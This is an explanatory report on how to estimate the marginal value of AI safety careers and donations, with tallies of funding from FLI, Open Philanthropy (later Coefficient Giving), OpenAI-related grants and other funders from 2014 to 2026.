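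For some decisions, the choice of denominator doesn't change the answer. Dewey suggested comparing the result with one in 10 billion, because fewer than 10 billion people are alive and together they may have a large influence over the future. A career with much worse odds than that is probably a poor use of one person's share of the influence. Even the lowest chance in the table is 10,000 times higher than that benchmark. The choice matters more when comparing AI safety with work on other existential risks, where the odds might be similar.

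### If AI might arrive early

The eventual size of the field depends on when the risky systems arrive, which nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt wrote the 2015 report mainly to compare safety work that assumes human-level AI within 20 years with work that assumes it 20 to 70 years away. He asked researchers at FHI to estimate the quantities in his models. Their median answers were that:

- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival
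- present work on the early problem would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people can better foresee what will be useful
- the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total
- the late problem had already received three times as much work

The choice of denominator reverses the ranking of the two problems. Dividing by all past and future work makes extra work on the early problem about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). Dividing by past work alone makes it only about two-thirds as valuable (0.22 × 3 = 0.66). Estimates of the ratio of total work also ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the models weakly favoured more work on early arrival.

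When the field's eventual size, *N*, is uncertain, the report also recommends averaging 1 ÷ *N* over the possible sizes instead of dividing by the average size, because the value of a career depends on 1 ÷ *N*. If the community is equally likely to end up with 200 or 1,800 people, its average size is 1,000, but the average of 1 ÷ *N* is 1 ÷ 360. If the risk is 10 percent in both cases, averaging 1 ÷ *N* raises the chance per career from 1 to 2.8 in a million. Most of the value comes from the case in which AI arrives while the field is still small.

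### Adding up past work

An estimate could also divide by cumulative effort instead of the field's present or eventual size. A reader proposed this in response to Taylor (2022), *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, which divided the chance that the whole research community would avert disaster by the community's expected size. The reader pointed out that Taylor's calculation gives the average value of a researcher, not the marginal value.

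The reader suggested instead that each doubling of cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, might remove 5 to 10 percent of the risk. This matches Cotton-Barratt's formula when the remaining uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude. Taylor accepted the point about marginal value and added a correction in which each extra researcher contributes slightly less than the one before. For example, if half the community could achieve 70 percent of the benefit, the marginal researcher would be worth about 38 percent as much as the average one.

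Farquhar's tally can supply a cumulative total in dollars. His figures for 2014 to 2016 sum to $11.59 million, of which 57 percent was spent in 2016. Suppose spending then reached his forecast of $9.09 million in 2017 and grew by 40 percent a year until risky systems arrived at the end of 2026. The eventual total would be about $646 million. This table shows what an extra $1 million looks like against each total, again with a 10 percent risk and 1 percent of it averted per doubling:

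| Total used | Amount | Share added by $1 million | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2016 | $6.56 million | 15% | $0.66 million |
| Cumulative, 2014 to 2016 | $11.59 million | 8.6% | $1.16 million |
| Eventual, to the end of 2026 | $646 million | 0.15% | $65 million |

The yearly and cumulative totals are close because the field had been growing fast. When spending doubles every year, the cumulative total is only about twice the latest year's. At 20 percent growth it is about six times as large, so the choice between the two totals matters more in a field that grows slowly. The $11.59 million is also too low as a measure of all past work, because MIRI and FHI were both active long before 2014. If spending before 2014 came to $10 million, which is only a guess, the extra $1 million would add 4.6 percent instead of 8.6 percent.

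The eventual total is about a hundred times the yearly total. The yearly total suits a plan to raise the whole field's effort by some percentage and keep it there. Because the field is growing, a donor who gave $1 million in 2016 to raise its effort by 15 percent would have to give about $29 million in 2026 to maintain that increase. The eventual total is the right one for a single gift that attracts no other money.

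Cotton-Barratt argued that people will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. A gift of $1 million pays for 40 days of the field's work at the spending rate Farquhar forecast for 2017, but only about two days at the 2026 rate in the example above. Unless the early gift attracts more money, the 40-day lead shrinks to two days by the time the risky systems arrive. If it does, more of the lead remains, and the true cost per basis point falls between the last two rows of the table.

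All these calculations depend on logarithmic returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives an example of linear returns, a pile of trash in a backyard that costs roughly the same per unit to remove. Each dollar removes the same amount however much people have already spent, so there is no reason to divide by total spending. The assumption can also make a large difference in AI safety. In one forum model of a field of 350 people, the value of an extra career was 49 in a million with logarithmic returns, but 10 in a million with linear returns. The two versions also differed in how much risk a much larger field would remove.

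In 2026 a student at the University of Pennsylvania posted a career calculator that uses cumulative effort. By default, it assumes that each doubling of this effort removes 5 percent of the risk. In the calculator, a student who graduates in 2029 has 3.6 working years before very capable AI arrives. A beginner counts as 30 percent of an average researcher for two years and 70 percent for the next two, so the graduate contributes about 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years. That is 0.011 percent of the roughly 15,000 for the whole field. The calculator counts only 30 percent of this contribution as extra, because someone else might have done the job just as well. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt's tool made no such adjustment.

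The student took the field's present size, about 1,100 people, from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. That is already more than the eventual size of 1,000 in the worked example. Dividing one career by 1,100 would give 0.09 percent, eight times the share from cumulative effort. The 15,000 researcher-years must include future work, because 1,100 people would need almost 14 years to do that much. If the field had always grown by 21 percent a year and continued to do so, it would reach 15,000 researcher-years in 2030, early in the graduate's career.

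The student later stopped endorsing the calculator's numbers, except as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The calculator's default risk of catastrophe was 0.75 percent. The student had attributed this figure to a group of forecasters, but their actual estimate was 25 percent. Correcting the error would raise the value of a career about 33-fold, much more than the eightfold difference between the two denominators.

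## How did Open Philanthropy and other large funders change the totals?

Large donors increased the money promised to AI safety much faster than the money spent on it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy alone awarded about $40 million, more than four times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend that year. But $30 million of it went to OpenAI, which received the money over three years and mostly did work other than safety.

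### Musk's gift and FLI's first grant round

Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015, shortly after its conference in Puerto Rico. MIRI and FHI each had an annual budget of about $1 million at the time, according to Open Philanthropy's first report on AI risk, so the gift could have funded both for about five years.

FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of research grants. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy reviewed the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, and concluded that $6 million would leave some promising proposals unfunded. It contributed another $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals that FLI's review panel considered strongest. Together, the two sources provided about $7.2 million for 37 projects.

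The extra money also helped with a restriction on Musk's gift. FLI had to pay out $2 million of the $6 million in each of three years, so funding many one-year projects would have left money unspent in the later years. Open Philanthropy's contribution could cover short projects, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period. The equal yearly payments probably explain why Farquhar's spending schedule for FLI grants is so even from 2016 onwards.

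Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to add money, so its contribution came to roughly $150,000 for each extra project. By the time of the update, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other projects' budgets.

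The same update raises doubts about how much new work the rest of the round paid for. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the money. It had also grown more concerned about researchers who present their existing work as relevant to safety and then carry on with it. Farquhar's tally counts all FLI grants as AI safety spending, so safety work probably grew less in 2016 than spending did.

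Many of the projects were also very small, with budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this led some strong applicants to withdraw. The FLI round helps explain how Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016, but many of them probably could not afford one full-time researcher.

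### Why Karnofsky thought the field was neglected

Karnofsky argued in May 2016 that Open Philanthropy's money would not duplicate what other funders were doing. Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI. Government funders were interested in the area but worked under heavy constraints, and other individual donors gave less or cared about different parts of the problem. Some existing organisations could have used substantially more money.

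Karnofsky's argument was as much about people as about money. He wanted top AI researchers to help lead the thinking about the risks, and more institutions with policy expertise to study how governments and companies should respond. Donors can encourage this, but usually only by supporting people and institutions for many years.

He therefore described the new priority mainly as a commitment of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. He was not sure the organization would find any very large grants to make that year. Three months later, it awarded $5.5 million to the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

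### Open Philanthropy's awards, 2015 to 2018

This table adds up Open Philanthropy's main awards for AI safety, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Awards included | Total | Total without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI's grant round 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI 5.5, MIRI 0.5, others 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2017 | OpenAI 30.0, MIRI 3.75, Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms 2.4, FHI 2.0, other research at Berkeley 1.45, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative 0.4 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
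| 2018 | FHI 7.8 to 17.3, first PhD fellowships 1.1 | 8.9 to 18.4 | 8.9 to 18.4 |

Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's giving on AI risk at about $7.5 million by that October. Subtracting the 2015 award leaves $6.3 million for 2016. For 2017, the amount for MIRI comes from the *Timeline of AI safety*, and the amounts for the two smallest awards come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Other grants, mostly to universities, would add a few million dollars to the totals for 2017 and 2018.

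The range for 2018 depends on how much of FHI's award to include. The initial £6 million was worth about $7.8 million, and the full £13.3 million about $17.3 million. Some of the award was for work on risks other than AI. Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, put Open Philanthropy's giving to all causes in 2018 at well over $100 million, so even the full award was less than a fifth of that total.

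Without OpenAI, awards grew by about 60 percent in 2017, from $6.3 million to $10.0 million. With OpenAI they grew more than sixfold.

Most of the larger awards covered several years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's $5.5 million was for five years, and Farquhar expected the center to spend only about $0.55 million by the end of 2017. The Montreal grant, which supported Bengio and several colleagues, was for four years, and MIRI's $3.75 million was for three.

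The PhD fellowships show that the size of an award is a poor guide to the number of people it supports. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* records about $1,135,000 over five years for seven students, or roughly $32,000 per student per year. This was less than 4 percent of the OpenAI grant, but it supported as many people as MIRI had research fellows at the end of 2016.

Totals from grant databases also depend on when and how someone searches them. Open Philanthropy now lists the same fellowships at $1,245,000, about 10 percent more. It also filed its general support for FLI under global catastrophic risks instead of AI, so a search limited to AI would miss $100,000 in 2017 and $250,000 in 2018.

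### Other donors

Rising cryptocurrency prices brought MIRI roughly $2.5 million in 2017, more than it spent that year. Tallinn gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative about $5 million in December 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started that year, let small donors pool their money. In 2018 FLI announced its second grant round, worth about $2 million for ten projects.

Open Philanthropy's awards, Tallinn's gift and the cryptocurrency donations total about $47.5 million for 2017, five times Farquhar's forecast of spending. Without the OpenAI grant, the total is $17.5 million, almost twice the forecast. Much of this money was for work in later years. Tallinn made his gift so late in December that the initiative could hardly have spent any of it that year.

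### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Most of that work was on making AI systems more capable.

Farquhar's forecast for 2017 already included $0.45 million for safety research at OpenAI, enough for one and a half researchers. Taking this out leaves $8.64 million for the rest of the field. The table adds OpenAI back in three ways, in millions of dollars:

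| What is counted for OpenAI | OpenAI in 2017 | Field total for 2017 | Growth from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole award | 30.0 | 38.6 | 489% |
| One year's payment | 10.0 | 18.6 | 184% |
| Safety research only | 0.45 | 9.1 | 39% |

Only the total for safety research is comparable with Farquhar's $6.56 million for 2016, which also left out OpenAI's other work. That total grew 39 percent in 2017, much less than the 100 percent growth of the year before, so it does not support a claim that spending on AI safety grew unusually fast in 2017. Counting one year's payment to OpenAI means comparing nearly all kinds of work there in 2017 with only its safety work in 2016. Counting the whole award has the same problem and also puts three years of money into one year, so OpenAI's funding appears to vanish in 2018, when Open Philanthropy was due to pay another $10 million.

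The $0.45 million figure may be too low, because Farquhar made his forecast a month before the award. If OpenAI spent a fifth of its first $10 million on safety, the field's total would be $10.6 million and growth would be 62 percent. If it spent half, the total would be $13.6 million and growth would be 108 percent, but half is probably too high for an organisation that worked mostly on capabilities.

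The award does support the narrower claim that large donors were quickly promising more money. Dividing by $38.6 million instead of $9.1 million would cut an estimate of what each dollar achieves by more than three quarters.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which even the safety share doesn't measure. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. If he made the company more careful, the grant could have reduced the risk without paying for any safety researchers. But the money could also have sped up development of the technology that worried Open Philanthropy.

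Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making this grant so much larger than its others. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Finally, OpenAI had other large donors, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one funder, which was a concern with smaller groups.

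Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI was one of the two leading organisations of its kind. Two of these advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections when it announced the grant. They make the judgement less independent, though not necessarily wrong.

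### Did funding fall off a cliff in 2018?

Farquhar warned in February 2017 of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when grants to FHI and to FLI's recipients were due to end. On his spending schedule, FLI's $7.2 million paid for about $2.2 million of work in 2017, a quarter of the spending he forecast for the whole field that year.

Farquhar also saw reasons why the drop might not happen. FLI had just announced its second round, and the MIT Media Lab had announced a $27 million centre, although the centre's plans were vague. He advised donors not to give up other urgent opportunities to prevent the drop, because new sources of money might appear.

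The largest organisations did receive new money. MIRI's spending rose by 72 percent in 2018, and FHI received its multi-million-pound award in October. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Montreal institute also contributed about $3.0 million for 2018, if each is divided evenly over its term. This is more than FLI's grants paid for in 2017, and it excludes OpenAI's $10 million. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2018 as a year when activity in the field became steadier.

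Small university projects may have done worse. FLI's second round had less than a third of the money of its first and funded 10 projects instead of 37. Even if all 10 continued first-round projects, the other 27 would have had to find money elsewhere or stop. Farquhar had thought that people trained on these projects might move to larger centres, so the field could keep researchers whose projects ended.

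Funding probably did not drop sharply in 2018, although Open Philanthropy's awards alone suggest that it did. The table's total falls by at least half, from $40.0 million in 2017 to between $8.9 million and $18.4 million in 2018, mainly because the 2017 figure includes the whole OpenAI grant.

### Was the field short of money or people?

In 2017 Dewey still considered AI safety highly neglected. Few other funders had entered over the past year, although he had thought growing interest in advanced AI might make the area crowded. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, believed technical research had surplus money and too few researchers.

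Both could be right, because one large donor may be enough when there are few good projects to fund. FLI's first round seems to fit this explanation. Applicants asked for about $93 million more than they received, but an extra $1.2 million was enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest. This suggests that another $93 million would have funded much weaker projects on average, though low budgets may have driven away some good applicants.

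MIRI's accounts for 2017 also suggest a shortage of people. It spent little more than a third of that year's donations, and it fell short of its planned spending mainly because some researchers left. Money was clearly not its main limit that year, although tax returns cannot show how many suitable candidates it might have hired with a larger budget.

The shortage was probably worst in AI strategy. Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build this field. The field needed people who understood international politics, technology policy and AI research, and no university discipline trained people in all three. He was more confident about technical research, because many academics already had the necessary skills and grants could help them change direction.

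The PhD fellowships could reduce the shortage, though slowly. Good Ventures reports that more than 180 students applied for the first class and seven, about 4 percent, received a fellowship. The low rate might mean that few applicants were suitable, or that the programme was too small for the number of good ones. Most of the fellows would not finish their degrees for several years. A donation in 2017 could therefore be useful even if there was nobody to hire that year, but estimates based on an immediate increase in research would be too optimistic.

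### Yearly funding since 2018

Estimates for later years are much higher, but they cover different funders and kinds of work. Many come from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025. Newer ones come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund.

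| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruism funding, as 80,000 Hours estimated from Open Philanthropy's grants |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk, as the philosopher Toby Ord estimated |
| 2020 | about $50 million | Spending on the problem, as Hilton estimated |
| 2024 | about $111 million | Grants from major funders, from McAleese's overview |
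| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments alone |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments alone |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Sum of the funders in Manifund's bulletin |
| 2026 | more than $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's expected commitments |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | Sum of expected giving in Manifund's bulletin |

The estimates for 2020 leave the field's early growth very uncertain. Spending that year would have been 5.5 times Farquhar's forecast for 2017 if it was $50 million, but only 10 percent above that forecast if it was at the bottom of Ord's range.

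For 2024, Coefficient Giving's own figure is about 50 percent higher than McAleese's figure for all major funders. McAleese worked from public grant databases, which leave out some awards. Coefficient Giving's figure also includes work on security and building the field, some of which McAleese may have left out.

McAleese's totals exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams, so they are not directly comparable with Farquhar's. McAleese estimates this spending separately at about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Farquhar's forecast for 2017 without industry was $6.99 million, so funding outside companies had grown about 16-fold by 2024. Including industry in only the 2017 figure would lower the growth to about 12-fold.

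Large multi-year awards made the trend hard to see. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by about $9 million a year but explained only about 40 percent of the variation between years. Extending it to 2025 gave $105 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed that year.

Estimates of growth since 2017 depend on whether they count the OpenAI grant. Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 was about nine times Open Philanthropy's 2017 awards with that grant included, and 35 times without it. The second figure is closer to the growth in AI safety funding, because most of OpenAI's work was on other things.

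Manifund's bulletin does not give an overall total, and its figures for individual funders are often best guesses. Adding them also counts some money twice, because some funders give to one another. The 2025 sum uses $409 million for Coefficient Giving, including $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported would lower the sum to about $508 million.

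The figures for 2026 are less certain. Manifund estimates $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, but the foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. Another $200 million is a target that Longview Philanthropy, a philanthropic adviser, has since removed from its website.

Even so, AI safety has more funders now than when Dewey spoke. Excluding Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, the funders in the bulletin expected to give about $600 million in 2026, almost four times the $157 million they gave in 2025.

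Commitments in 2026 also overstate that year's spending. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, more than 50 times Farquhar's estimate of the field's spending in 2016. But some of its largest grants cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical research group, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, $68 million over three. Together these grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but would pay for only about $58 million of work a year.

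The shortage of people continues. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own lack of staff was the main limit on its impact.

If annual spending on AI safety reached $1 billion, the field would score 4 for neglectedness on 80,000 Hours' scale, compared with the 8 that Wiblin gave it in 2017. Assuming logarithmic returns and the same level of risk, an extra dollar would then achieve about a hundredth as much as it would if spending were $10 million a year.
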